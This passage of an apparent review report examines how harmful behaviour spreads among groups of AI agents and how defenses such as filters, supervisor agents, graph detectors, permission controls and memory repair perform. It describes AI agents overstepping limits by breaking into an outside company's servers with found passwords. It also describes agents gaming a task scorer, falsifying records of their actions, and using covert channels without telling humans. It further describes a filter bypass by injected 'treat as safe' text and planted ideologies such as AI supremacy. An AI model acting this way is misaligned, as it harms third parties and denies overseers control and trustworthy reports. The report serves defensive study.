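The misinformation study comes closer, since its count includes reposts by benign agents. But Ren and colleagues don't track whether individual benign agents later write false posts of their own or keep spreading the stories after the malicious agents are gone.

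In a simulation by Yang and colleagues, the same account posted true and false versions of four news stories to about a million agents, none of them malicious. For all four stories, more of the text in later posts resembled the false version than the true one. But the comparison was based on shared words, so a post that disputed a false story could also count as resembling it.

In the political campaign experiment, ordinary agents began using the campaign's hashtag. Of the agents that already shared the campaign's views and eventually used the hashtag, more than 80% had done so by the time they had seen ten campaign posts. Agents with opposing views generally needed more exposure. Orlando and colleagues caution that using the hashtag doesn't necessarily mean supporting the campaign, and reposting a message that contained it counted as using it.

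In the fraud simulations, some benign agents worked together against the malicious ones. They blocked and reported scammers, and in one conversation two of them planned a series of posts about online safety. Ren and colleagues gave these as examples but did not measure how often they occurred.

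## Defenses: filters, repair, supervision and isolation

The bans and labels in Ren and colleagues' simulations depend on a platform that can watch every account. A developer who runs a group of agents can step in at other points by filtering what users send, repairing an agent's instructions, having one agent check another's work, cutting connections between agents, or deleting harmful items from an agent's memory.

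Chinese research groups have tried filters, repair, supervision and isolation, and some of these defenses kept harm during an attack close to the level seen without one. But few of the tests measured a defense's drawbacks when there was no attack, and even fewer used an attacker who knew about the defense.

### Filtering the user's request

Zhang and colleagues compared several defenses against PsySafe's combined attack, which puts malicious traits into both the user's request and the system prompts. They ran the tests in AutoGen on the smaller set of 60 safe and 65 dangerous tasks. As before, process danger means that at least one agent acted dangerously, and joint danger means that all agents did so in the same round.

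| Defense | Safe tasks: process danger | Safe tasks: joint danger, round one | Safe tasks: joint danger, round three | Dangerous tasks: process danger | Dangerous tasks: joint danger, round one | Dangerous tasks: joint danger, round three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% | 98.4% | 38.4% | 21.5% |
| Llama Guard filter | 98.3% | 50.0% | 45.0% | 49.2% | 26.2% | 13.8% |
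| GPT-4 filter | 83.3% | 41.6% | 38.3% | 4.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Police agent | 100.0% | 41.6% | 15.0% | 98.4% | 38.4% | 4.6% |
| Doctor agent | 21.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.2% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

A filter reads the user's request and blocks it if it looks dangerous. Llama Guard, a Meta model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, blocked 32 of the 65 dangerous tasks but only one of the 60 safe ones. GPT-4 blocked about 62 dangerous tasks and ten safe ones. The attack probably gets past the filters on safe tasks because the task is harmless and the attack describes a cruel personality without asking for anything dangerous.

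A filter at this point also has no access to system prompts or messages between agents, so it would miss harm that starts inside the group.

### Supervising and repairing agents

PsySafe's police agent checks the other agents' replies and tells them to correct dangerous ones. It can only react to what they have already written, so process danger stayed at 100.0% on safe tasks. In later rounds, joint danger on safe tasks fell to 15.0%, compared with 45.0% without the police agent. On dangerous tasks, it fell to 4.6% with the police agent and 21.5% without it. Late correction may be good enough for a conversation, but an agent that can run code or send email might do damage before the police agent corrects it.

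The doctor agent tries to prevent the first dangerous reply by repairing system prompts:

1. Before acting, each agent takes PsySafe's 12-statement personality test.
2. If the score is too high, the doctor receives the agent's answers and system prompt.
3. The doctor rewrites the prompt, turning negative traits into positive ones and keeping the job description.
4. The agent takes the test again, and the process repeats until the score is low enough.

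The doctor defense was the most effective on safe tasks, with no joint danger in any round, but the reported scores don't fit the procedure. Zhang and colleagues set treatment to stop at a score of 20. An agent reaches that score with two "describes me somewhat" answers, or a single "definitely me", if it answers "not me" to everything else. Unattacked AutoGen agents averaged between 31 and 33, so the doctor would have treated healthy agents as corrupted. Treated agents averaged 44.23 on safe tasks and 41.20 on dangerous ones, far above the 20 they were supposed to reach before acting.

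The appendix contains the doctor's instructions but no limit on the number of repeats, so it doesn't resolve the contradiction. The researchers may have stopped the process early. Or agents may have passed the test and then picked up malicious traits again from the user's request, which the doctor does not rewrite. That would also help explain why at least one agent still acted dangerously in 21.6% of safe tasks.

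The doctor undoes the attacker's changes to an agent's own instructions. Its success is little evidence that it would stop contagion, because the experiment doesn't show whether it would help an agent whose instructions are clean but whose colleague is malicious. The doctor also depends on a personality test that can miss an attack, as it did when AutoGen agents received the attack text only in the user's request.

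Huang and colleagues proposed two remedies for faulty agents, both based on checking messages rather than personalities. With the "challenger", each agent checks each incoming message for deliberate errors before starting its own task. The "inspector" is a separate agent that reads the conversation so far and rewrites any new message that seems to contain deliberate errors or unsafe behavior.

An inspector can fix a mistake before it reaches the next agent, whereas a challenger only labels the message as unsafe. But the inspector is a single point of failure, because a wrong correction goes to everyone who would have read the original. Both remedies require a difficult judgment about intent, although a team usually needs to know only whether the work is correct. McAllister and colleagues' fixer agent, which almost eliminated the damage in linear programming teams, had the simpler job of repairing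 the code.

### Cutting off corrupted agents

G-Safeguard uses the pattern of messages in a group to find corrupted agents. After each round of conversation, it goes through three steps:

1. It builds a graph of the conversation. A small language model turns each agent's messages into a list of numbers that represents their meaning, and does the same for the messages sent along each connection.
2. A trained detector estimates how likely each agent is to be corrupted. The detector is a graph neural network, which repeatedly updates each agent's numbers using those of the agents that write to it and the messages they sent. It then converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1.
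3. It removes the outgoing connections of the agents it considers corrupted. They can still receive messages in the next round but can't send any.

Wang and colleagues trained the detector on conversations in which they knew who the attackers were. Training penalizes confident mistakes most. If the detector gives an attacker a 90% chance of being corrupted, the penalty is −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11, but if it gives a 10% chance, the penalty is −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.30.

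In this study, the attack success rate is the share of agents that give wrong or malicious output. It appears to exclude the attackers, because it started at 0% in groups of 20 agents that included attackers. It does include ordinary mistakes, so in a chain of GPT-4o-mini agents answering common-sense questions, the rate was already 29.06% before the agents exchanged any messages. Without G-Safeguard, it rose to 38.12%, 44.06% and 45.93% over three rounds. With G-Safeguard, it started at 26.88% and then went to 27.50%, 29.06% and 27.50%. The defense stopped nearly all the additional errors but did not correct the original ones.

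The table gives this result and four others.

| Attack | Model and topology | Before messages | After three rounds, no defense | After three rounds, G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent argues for wrong answers | GPT-4o-mini, chain | 29.06% | 45.93% | 27.50% |
| Agent argues for wrong answers | DeepSeek-V3, random | 23.75% | 76.25% | 32.18% |
| Agent relays instructions hidden in tool output | GPT-4o-mini, chain | 3.07% | 36.54% | 2.96% |
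| Agent relays instructions hidden in tool output | Claude 3.5 Haiku, chain | 5.83% | 20.83% | 29.16% |
| Agent has false information in memory | Claude 3.5 Haiku, chain | 11.11% | 50.88% | 38.60% |

The tool attack on GPT-4o-mini is also evidence of contagion. The researchers chose hidden instructions that had failed against this model, then had an attacking agent extract them and pass them to the other agents. More than a third of the agents showed the harmful behavior. The model can apparently resist an instruction in a tool's output but follow it when it comes from another agent.

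Claude 3.5 Haiku did worse against the tool attack with G-Safeguard than without it in all four topologies. The defense also failed to help DeepSeek-V3 in the chain and tree. For the chain, the main results give 42.67% both with and without the defense, but the appendix gives 50.88% with it. The detector may have silenced agents that were helping others resist, but this is a guess because the researchers don't report false alarms separately. All the training conversations came from groups running on GPT-4o-mini, and the results suggest that the detector's training doesn't transfer equally well to every model and attack.

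A detector trained on groups of eight agents also worked in larger groups, reducing the attack success rate from 50.77% to 11.54% in a group of 65 and from 22.81% to 2.19% in a group of 80. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't prevent the first agents from becoming corrupted, since it needs their messages to detect them.

Cutting connections also does little harm to performance in these tests because every agent knows the question and can answer alone. A team like MetaGPT's would need a replacement Architect as well as a detector, because the Engineer can't work without a design.

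### Controlling messages and memory

G-Safeguard lets agents talk freely until one looks suspicious. *AgentSafe* (Mao, Meng and colleagues, 2025) instead limits what each agent can send and store from the start. Miao Yu, Fanci Meng and Kun Wang worked on both defenses.

Every agent in AgentSafe has a permission level and can send messages only to agents at its own level or below. A language model also looks for names in each message and checks whether the sender is pretending to be someone else.

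The recipient's memory has a layer for each level of sensitivity, plus a "junk" layer. A message enters a layer only if the sender has a high enough permission level and the text is similar enough to a written list of criteria. All other messages go into the junk layer. A language model periodically reviews the memory and moves false or irrelevant information to the junk layer.

The researchers tested this on invented people and employees, each with facts that only certain others should know. For example, one man's family knows about his mother's illness, while strangers know only about his hobbies. One attacker joined six other agents. The score, called the defense rate, is the share of attacks that the agents resist.

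| Attack | Turn 5, no defense | Turn 5, AgentSafe | Turn 50, no defense | Turn 50, AgentSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting private information through an intermediary | 34.24% | 80.67% | 27.85% | 55.20% |
| Mixing harmless and sensitive topics | 50.32% | 85.93% | 55.00% | 82.50% |
| Flooding memory with false or irrelevant information | 26.88% | 96.88% | 14.38% | 88.51% |
| Posing as a trusted agent | 30.91% | 77.48% | 23.13% | 45.83% |

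AgentSafe helped against every attack. Its abstract claims defense rates above 80%, but on the social data this held for only two of the four attacks after 50 turns. On the company data, the defense rate stayed above 80% against only one attack. The weakest result was against an attacker that poses as a trusted agent, which is a problem because the design relies heavily on knowing who sent a message.

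Most of these tests concern leaks of private information. The memory-flooding attack is closest to the false beliefs that Ju and colleagues studied, and AgentSafe did best against it. But in their chatrooms, benign agents came to repeat the false claim themselves. Such an agent would pass the identity check because it is who it claims to be, and it could also have the right permission level, so only the content check could stop the claim.

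The permission rule also has a drawback: if managers have higher levels than programmers, a programmer can't report a fault to a manager. Mao and colleagues don't measure how this affects a team's work. They report that AgentSafe reduced the amount of text the models processed by 60% under attacks on private information and by 75% under attacks on memory, because it filtered out useless messages.

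### Removing an infection from an agent's memory

An altered image like the one in Agent Smith needs a different kind of defense because every agent that stores it can pass it on. An earlier defense, Cowpox, spreads a "cure" image that agents' searches rank above the harmful one. Cowpox eventually suppresses the harmful behavior, but agents then keep choosing the cure image and their conversations become more alike.

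Ma and colleagues, two of them at Sichuan University and one at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, tried to remove the harmful image without replacing it. Before an agent talks to others, it simulates conversations with itself, playing several people with different names and personalities (four in the standard version, in two pairs). In each pair, one person plans a topic, picks an image from the agent's album and asks the other a question about it.

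A healthy agent should pick different images for different people, while an infected one tends to pick the altered image every time. The researchers measure this variety with entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is each image's share of the choices. The entropy is 0 if both pairs pick the same image and −2 × 0.5 × ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69 if they pick different ones. The researchers also measure how much the simulated conversations differ in meaning. The method diagnoses an infection only if both measures are low compared with healthy agents' scores.

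Using both measures matters because healthy agents also repeat themselves by chance. An agent choosing at random from ten images would pick the same one for both pairs 10% of the time. In one test, entropy alone gave false alarms for 12.32% of healthy agents, and adding the second measure reduced this to 6.79%. Using different personalities matters even more, since the method found only 22.90% of infections when the agent played identical people.

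The treatment depends on how long the agent seems to have had the image. If its simulated conversations have changed sharply since the last check, the infection is probably recent, and the agent deletes its newest image and conversation. Otherwise, it tests each half of its album and keeps splitting any half that seems infected until no more than three images are left, then deletes those.

The researchers simulated 128 agents for 64 rounds, starting with four infected agents. The table shows one version of the attack on two of the four models they tested. "Variety kept" compares the total entropy of the agents' image choices with that of a group that was not attacked.

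| Model | Defense | Agents infected at least once | Highest share infected at one time | Variety kept after 64 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 100.00% | 100.00% | 27.16% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Cowpox | 94.53% | 40.62% | 42.13% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Foresight-guided | 0.00% | 0.00% | 100.00% |
| InternVL2-8B | None | 100.00% | 92.19% | 14.14% |
| InternVL2-8B | Cowpox | 100.00% | 74.22% | 18.20% |
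| InternVL2-8B | Foresight-guided | 0.00% | 0.00% | 54.41% |

In the worst of the eight attack versions on LLaVA, seven of the 128 agents (5.47%) became infected at some point. Where the result was zero, the method removed the image from the four original carriers before they could pass it on. This setup favors the defense because it can check every agent before the first real conversation.

The InternVL2-8B result shows that the method doesn't always preserve variety, although it did much better than Cowpox. The paper gives the same infection figures for this model and InstructBLIP-7B, both without a defense and with Cowpox. One set was probably copied by mistake, so the InternVL2-8B figures may be wrong.

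In a separate test on 1,000 agents, the treatment removed 97.7% of the harmful images and kept 80.6% of the harmless ones. Some loss of harmless images is unavoidable because the search deletes a small group of images even if only one is harmful. The simulated conversations also roughly double the running time.

In the infection model proposed by Tencent's Wu and colleagues, deleting the image speeds up recovery, and cutting connections reduces the number of agents an affected agent can reach. Wu and colleagues have not tested the defenses they propose, and neither measure was designed for an agent that inherits an unsafe plan through a handoff.

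### The price in lost cooperation

An agent that trusts other agents less may be safer but also less useful. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025), a study from outside China, measured both effects. While seven agents ran a simulated chemistry laboratory, an attacker sent one of them an instruction meant to make the group cause an explosion. The agents often passed the instruction on in their own words.

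The researchers tested two defenses, safety instructions and "vaccines", each in a passive and an active version. The passive instructions, placed in the system prompt, told agents to be wary of suspicious messages, and the active ones also told them to stop such messages from spreading. A vaccine was a false memory of receiving a different malicious request. In the passive version, the agent remembered refusing the request, and in the active version, it also remembered warning others.

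The researchers measured cooperation by counting how many unusual but harmless requests the agents accepted. The table shows averages over five OpenAI models.

| Defense | Runs without an explosion | Unusual harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

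Safety instructions prevented about 11 explosions per 100 runs but made agents reject many more harmless requests. In an extreme case, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, active instructions raised the share of runs without an explosion from 80.6% to 100% but cut acceptance of harmless requests from 91.7% to 16.7%. The passive vaccine also prevented every explosion with this model while acceptance stayed at 91.7%, so the loss of cooperation depends on which defense is used.

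The best defense varied by model. Active instructions made GPT-3.5 Turbo less safe, lowering its share of runs without an explosion from 86.1% to 66.7%, and the passive vaccine did not help GPT-4o-mini. With 36 runs per model and defense, small differences could be due to chance. Peigné and colleagues note that accepting odd requests is only a rough measure of cooperation. They did not assess the quality of the laboratory's research.

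Huang and colleagues' challenger could do similar harm, because agents using it are told as fact that one of the others is malicious. In a group with no malicious agent, this is false, and some agents may start mistaking honest work for sabotage. Running the challenger in such groups and counting both rejected messages and completed tasks would show whether this happens.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

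Ma and colleagues report false alarms more fully than the other Chinese studies of defenses inside a group. Across eight versions of the attack, their method found 88.44% to 100% of infected agents and wrongly flagged 5.71% to 7.05% of healthy ones. Of its alarms, 84.65% to 88.19% were correct.

The last figure depends on how many agents are infected. According to the paper, 70% of the 800 agents in this test were infected, but the reported rates fit only if 30% were. In the main simulation, only four of 128 agents start infected. At a 6% false alarm rate, the first check would flag about seven healthy agents along with the four infected ones, so most alarms would be wrong.

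After the infection is gone, any further alarms are false. If the false-alarm rate stayed at 6% and each agent ran a check every round, a healthy agent would be treated unnecessarily about four times in 64 rounds. This would only remove a few images, which new ones would soon replace. A mistake by G-Safeguard could do more harm, because wrongly silencing one agent in a chain cuts off the agents before it from those after it.

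### Attackers who know about the defense

GPT-4 was the best filter in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. To test it against an attacker who knows that it is filtering requests, they added text telling it to regard the content as safe. Its detection rate on dangerous tasks fell from 95.0% to 6.2%, and process danger rose from 4.6% to 89.2%.

On safe tasks, the filter then detected nothing, yet joint danger in round one was 36.6%, compared with 50.0% without a defense. The added text may have affected the agents themselves, or the difference may be chance. If it is chance, a 13-percentage-point gap on PsySafe's smaller set of tasks isn't enough to show that a defense works. The much larger effects of the doctor, and of the police agent in round three, would still stand out.

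The filter failed because it was a language model reading text that the attacker had written. The police agent, the inspector and AgentSafe's identity check have the same weakness in principle. The doctor does too, because an attacker who knows about the personality test could tell the agent to give reassuring answers, though Zhang and colleagues did not try this.

G-Safeguard's detector doesn't follow instructions in the messages it reads, so this trick should not work on it directly. But Wang and colleagues trained and tested it on the same three types of attack. An attacker who knew about the detector could try to write like an honest agent, making small errors instead of arguing openly for a wrong answer. In Ren and colleagues' fraud simulations, malicious agents that could learn from earlier bans became harder to catch, which suggests that this is a real concern.

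The tests of AgentSafe used attacks such as impersonation and mixing harmless topics with sensitive ones, which target the kind of controls it uses. These attacks are a harder test than ones that ignore permissions, but the attackers did not adapt them to AgentSafe's particular checks.

The foresight-guided method detects Agent Smith's image because agents choose it so often. An attacker who knew this could design an image that agents choose less often. That infection would be harder to notice, but each carrier would also pass it on less often, perhaps too rarely to sustain an outbreak.

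## What the results say about large populations of deployed agents

Most experiments on harmful spread involve a few agents, at least one of which the researchers corrupted in advance. The results predict what happens among thousands of deployed agents only if five conditions hold. Some agent must start misbehaving without an experimenter's help, and it must have contact with other agents. Some of those agents must adopt the behavior, and they must pass it on. Affected agents must also recover slowly enough that the behavior doesn't die out early.

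Incidents in 2026 support the first two conditions well. The other three are harder to judge because agents that misbehave together may have influenced one another or may have had the same reasons to misbehave.

| Condition | In most experiments | In the incidents of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First cases | Researchers create them | Many agents tried to cheat on impossible tasks |
| Contact | Researchers provide it | Agents found channels that nobody had intended |
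| Adoption | Measured, often on old models | Likely, but hard to separate from shared causes |
| Onward transmission | Seldom measured | Clear for information and methods, unclear for the willingness to misbehave |
| Slow recovery | Seldom measured | Few agents stopped on their own, but their runs ended within days |

### An unauthorized message board

In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string. An estimated 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way.

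OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in its own closed-off environment. But they all downloaded software from the same internal store, and an agent stuck on an impossible task discovered that other agents could read the names of folders it created there. On the evening of July 8, it used a folder name to ask for help.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, used the messages and about 1,300 agent transcripts to reconstruct what followed. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, which both study risks from AI. They found that 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages within three hours. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

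Most of the agents were trying to get a passing score on tasks they couldn't solve. They had already worked out how to produce the secret strings without breaking in, and could have passed by submitting them. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them, so they tried to find out how the scorer worked.

That search led the agents to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. One agent found working passwords for the site on July 10 and posted them. Early the next day it found a way to read files on the company's servers. Within hours, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. About 700 agents joined in all.

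Many of the agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One continued anyway, citing the impossibility of the task and "peers doing it". The investigators found one agent that declined to take part. Between three and six considered alerting humans, but none did so.

### Shared causes and transmission

Much of this could have happened without any agent influencing another. About 95% of the participants ran on the same unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. They had similar tasks, many of them impossible, and access to the same software store.

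The boards themselves are evidence of shared causes. Agents were already using one on June 26, and OpenAI erased it on July 6 when it replaced the store. Two more appeared on July 8, and the agent that started the larger one didn't know about the other.

The main board's growth also looks only partly like an outbreak. It slowed after the first three hours, with 76 agents posting by the sixth hour. Many more joined on July 10 and 11, when OpenAI launched further batches. In Gu and colleagues' infection model, new cases come from a fixed population, but OpenAI kept adding agents that faced the same problem and could find the same board.

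The personal mailbox, a folder where other agents could leave messages, seems to have arisen through both independent invention and copying. An agent created the first one on July 9, and nobody used it. About five hours later another agent created one, apparently without having seen the first. Some hours after that, a third agent looked at an existing mailbox and wrote that it would adopt the "new convention". An observer who only counted mailboxes would have mistaken the second agent's apparently independent invention for copying.

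Agents undoubtedly passed information and methods to one another. Hundreds of agents used access to Hugging Face that one agent had found. After another agent posted a way to falsify the record of its own actions, others reproduced it and shared improvements. At least 96 transcripts contain falsified entries, although those the investigators noticed were all small tests.

It is less clear whether agents passed on the willingness to misbehave. The model, the tasks and the board were the same before and after participation jumped on July 11, so the news of a breakthrough probably caused the jump. But most of the agents that responded had already been trying to cheat for hours or days. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, also points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat.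 Anderson still thinks the group made its members' behavior worse but calls the strength of the effect "not yet clear".

Better evidence of influence comes from agents that deliberately risked crashing their own runs so that others could learn from the result. One promised to do so, tried to put it off, and went ahead after another agent pressed it to keep its word. An agent working alone would have had no reason to do this. But many of these agents believed they had already spoiled their own scores, so the sacrifice may have seemed small. OpenAI had also trained agents to collaborate in some settings, and they may have treated a message from an unfamiliar agent as an assignment.

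Agents could also pass restraint to each other. One agent with access to an email account asked the board whether it should write to the owner of a private dataset. Another objected that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get access, and the first agent dropped the idea.

Wijk and colleagues could not separate these explanations because they had transcripts mainly from agents that had used the board. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, only 6% of them participated, and the behavior of the other 94% would show how often similar agents attacked outside companies without any encouragement. The investigators also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of the material.

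The incident also does not show how long agents stay affected. Many of them stopped at the same moment early on July 12, probably because something outside the group ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

### Other reports, in the United States and China

The Tencent study describes a second message board, on a public wiki called DSEWiki. Wu and colleagues cite a reconstruction of the wiki's edit history, which found about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems. The agents exchanged answers and ways around restrictions. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents used a public wiki as a message board. The researchers list several ways the agents could have ended up in the same place, including a hidden channel, something in their shared instructions, and independent discovery. They conclude that they can't tell which explanation is right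 from the meeting alone.

Another company's agents have behaved similarly. According to Anderson, copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 in supposedly separate runs coordinated through public code repositories during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, and some used accounts that other agents had created.

No comparable incident involving Chinese models was public by the end of September. For *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (AsiaOne, 2026), Reuters reporters examined more than 200 documents and found at least 20 studies since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or tested their limits. Most were controlled experiments, many designed to provoke failures. The reporters found no evidence that such agents had escaped to the wider internet on their own or avoided shutdown.

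That is weak evidence of safety, because companies may not report incidents, as Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Reuters. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, suggested that Chinese developers might not encounter such cases until they had more advanced systems. The 20 studies also provide little evidence about spread, since an agent can deceive its user without affecting any other agent.

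### Planting an idea and following it

Anthropic's research on transmission starts with a known first case, which makes later steps easier to trace. Papadopoulos and colleagues study "mind viruses", their term for ideas that lead agents to spread them after adopting them.

In the first of two set-ups, six agents worked on a shared programming project for 30 turns each. One agent could only send messages, and its system prompt gave it an ideology and an urge to spread it. Two of the ideologies, concern for whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems, were mostly harmless. The other two favored dominance, either of one country over the world or of AI over humans. The researchers had another language model revise the system prompts over several generations and kept the ones that spread best.

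The test of adoption was strict. At the end, each agent learned that its working context was about to be erased and got one last chance to write in its memory file. A judge model scored the file from 0 to 3, and only a 3, for clear support of the ideology, counted as adoption, so discussing the ideology politely was not enough. The test can miss cases. DeepSeek V3.2 adopted AI supremacy but did not record the AI welfare idea in its memory, which the researchers attribute mainly to the model's limited ability.

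The harmful ideologies generally spread less well. AI supremacy took hold among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Gemini agents that adopted it dropped their work and often discussed converting or "purging" teammates, even in conversations between agents that had both started without the ideology. Seriously harmful actions were rare, but in one of 20 trials an agent tried to send commands to the cloud system around it.

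When the planted agent could contact only one teammate, the idea rarely reached the other four. Much of the spread in the fully connected team therefore came directly from the planted agent. The same may be true of many of the Chinese experiments with one attacker.

### Ideas that travel along a chain

The second set-up tests whether an agent that adopts the idea passes it on. Agents meet in pairs, and between meetings the software erases everything except their files. An agent that has adopted the idea then meets a new, clean agent, and so on for up to ten steps.

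Some ideologies were almost intact after all ten steps. With others, agents kept passing on the instruction to spread the message, but the idea attached to it faded. A demand for AI rights turned into a general promise to treat the next agent as real, and a message about dependence on American technology became one about the computer's operating system. Messages that required word-for-word copying kept their content. In Men and colleagues' simulated towns, false answers also changed as agents retold them, which made them harder to find.

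The researchers also tried to spread four harmful actions: advertising a cryptocurrency in a text file, secretly marking a user's code, deleting a user's files, and installing software from an unknown source. All four spread on both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, even though Haiku had resisted openly harmful ideologies. The messages presented the actions as useful, for example by describing file deletion as tidying up a shared machine. GPT-5.4 had rejected AI supremacy in the team experiment, but it was about as easy to infect with these actions as Haiku.

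These tests estimate how often an infected agent infects the next one, which most of the Chinese studies do not. The rate depended on where the agent had stored the message. In 88% of cases the message was in a file that the software adds to the system prompt, and the agent infected its partner 55% of the time. In the other 12% it was in an ordinary file, and the rate was 17%. Most of the failures there happened because the agent never mentioned the message. The average is 0.88 × 55% + 0.12 × 17%, or about 50%. At that rate, an outbreak could grow if each infected agent met more than two clean ones.

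That estimate applies to conditions that favored spread. The researchers had selected the most infectious messages. The agents had no work to do, could rewrite part of their own system prompts, and were connected to a partner automatically. Agents with tasks spread the messages less, mainly because they got distracted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted completely, and even the first agent, which had the message in its own instructions, deleted it and warned its partner.

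A warning in the system prompt almost completely stopped messages from spreading. It told agents that some others carried self-spreading ideas, and that they should refuse any request to do something and pass the request on. The researchers then developed more than 150 new messages over 15 generations against Haiku agents with this warning, and none spread beyond the first agent it reached. In many meetings, the warned agent also persuaded its infected partner to remove the message. In the infection model, a warning like this would both lower adoption and speed up recovery.

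The warning works because a self-spreading message has to include a request to pass it on, which makes it recognizable. Most messages on OpenAI's board had no such request and offered a password, a result or a shortcut that the recipient wanted anyway, so the same warning might have made little difference there. Another reason for caution is that some of the safety instructions Peigné and colleagues tested also made agents refuse harmless requests.

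### What happened on a real network of agents

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had tens of thousands of participants at its peak. It is a better test of open populations than OpenAI's board because its agents belong to many people and run on different models.

Papadopoulos and colleagues searched posts from before March 18, 2026 for attempts to start a mind virus. About 700,000 posts remained after they removed a large spam campaign. Using a keyword search and a judge model, they found about 2,000 attempts by some 400 accounts. There were therefore plenty of first cases and plenty of contact.

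The results show almost no onward transmission. In the clearest example, a post asked agents to write in a certain forum, copy the full invitation into every later post, and save the rule in memory. Seven accounts that posted at the same steady rate, probably under one person's control, produced most of the traffic. Some other agents obeyed the invitation, but posting soon died out once the seven accounts stopped. The invitation spread one step at most. A mock religion called Crustafarianism lasted a little longer after its main promoter slowed down, but people had heard about it and may have told their agents to join.

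The search relied on explicit phrases such as requests to repost, so it could have missed subtler influence. However, tests on a laboratory copy of the site support the search's result. The methods that had worked in the chain failed there, partly because agents distrusted social media posts and partly because unrelated posts diluted the message. The researchers got moderate spread on Gemini 3 Flash only by adding a conventional computer virus that overwrote the agent's instructions.

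### Harm without an attacker

Groups can also behave worse than their members even when no member has been corrupted. Anderson cites a study by Shen and colleagues (separate from the one on topology) that found that organizations of AI agents often behaved more unethically than the same model acting alone. One possible explanation is diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to someone else.

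That tendency may have played a part on OpenAI's board. One agent considered reporting the exposed passwords but decided it wasn't its task. Others couldn't see any way to reach a human, which may be an easier problem to fix.

Diffusion of responsibility can arise without a first case or onward transmission, so the reproduction number doesn't measure it. If a company ran a thousand separate teams of agents, all of them could have this weakness without any contact between them. Cutting connections between teams or detecting malicious agents would not help.

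### Why Shanghai AI Laboratory did not rate collusion

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a July 2025 report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, shows how hard it is to turn a group experiment into a risk rating. The laboratory tested 18 models for seven kinds of risk. Models in the green zone are suitable for routine use with monitoring, those in the yellow zone need stronger safeguards, and those in the red zone should not be developed or deployed further until the risk is lower.

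The report tests collusion with the fraud simulation by Ren and colleagues. Its summary places every model in the green or yellow zone, seemingly for all seven risks, but the results table marks collusion "N/A". A footnote explains that collusion is a systemic risk, which can't be assessed only from how a model's capability relates to risk. The report does give models safety scores for collusion and notes that newer models tend to score lower.

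Leaving out the rating was sensible because the outcome depended heavily on things other than the model being tested, such as which model the victims ran on and whether the malicious agents could talk privately. A useful rating would have to describe a whole deployment, including who the agents interact with and what they can send. But readers can easily mistake a blank entry for a low risk, and the blank gives developers no threshold for acting.

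### How much to worry

People who think large populations of agents pose a serious risk can point to a gap in current safety testing. Anderson finds only two multi-agent evaluations in developers' published safety reports: some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5, and a simulated market in which agents run competing businesses. Testing one agent at a time would not have shown that OpenAI's agents could do things together that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not do alone. It would also miss the rise in harmful actions that Tencent's researchers measured after handoffs.

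Contact between agents is likely to increase. Anthropic's researchers expect in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) that agents may interact with one another more than people do, though they are very uncertain what that will look like. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), adds that when agents from different organizations interact, failures can arise that no single organization can stop. One of the investigators of the July attack called it "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence. OpenAI ran the agents in that attack, but Hugging Face had to revoke their access and ask a third company to shut them out of a customer's system.

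There are also strong reasons to be less alarmed. Most of the high percentages in the Chinese studies come from experiments with planted attackers, and many come from models that are two or three years old. Some newer models are much harder to corrupt. A short warning stopped the best self-spreading messages that Anthropic's researchers could produce, and nothing on Moltbook clearly spread beyond one step. Papadopoulos and colleagues also doubt that attackers currently have much use for contagion. Someone who has compromised one agent on a shared machine already has access to the machine, and someone who wants to influence a social network can flood it with posts. The July attack also happened under unusual conditions, since OpenAI had switched off its monitoring and weakened the models' refusals for the hacking tests.

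The common criticism that simulations are artificial when every agent runs the same model now looks weaker. Gu and colleagues mostly gave their million agents the same model, and on OpenAI's board one model accounted for about 95% of the participants. A company that starts thousands of copies of its best model on similar work creates this kind of population, and a weakness in one copy is likely to be a weakness in all of them.

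The two sides are partly talking about different populations. Serious collective harm has already occurred where many copies of one capable model worked on the same hard problem and had a shared place to leave messages. There is good evidence of attempts to spread harmful behavior among mixed agents that meet on the open internet, but very little evidence of sustained spread. The old attack success rates can't be used to forecast either case, because they depend on the models, the attack and which agents could talk to each other.

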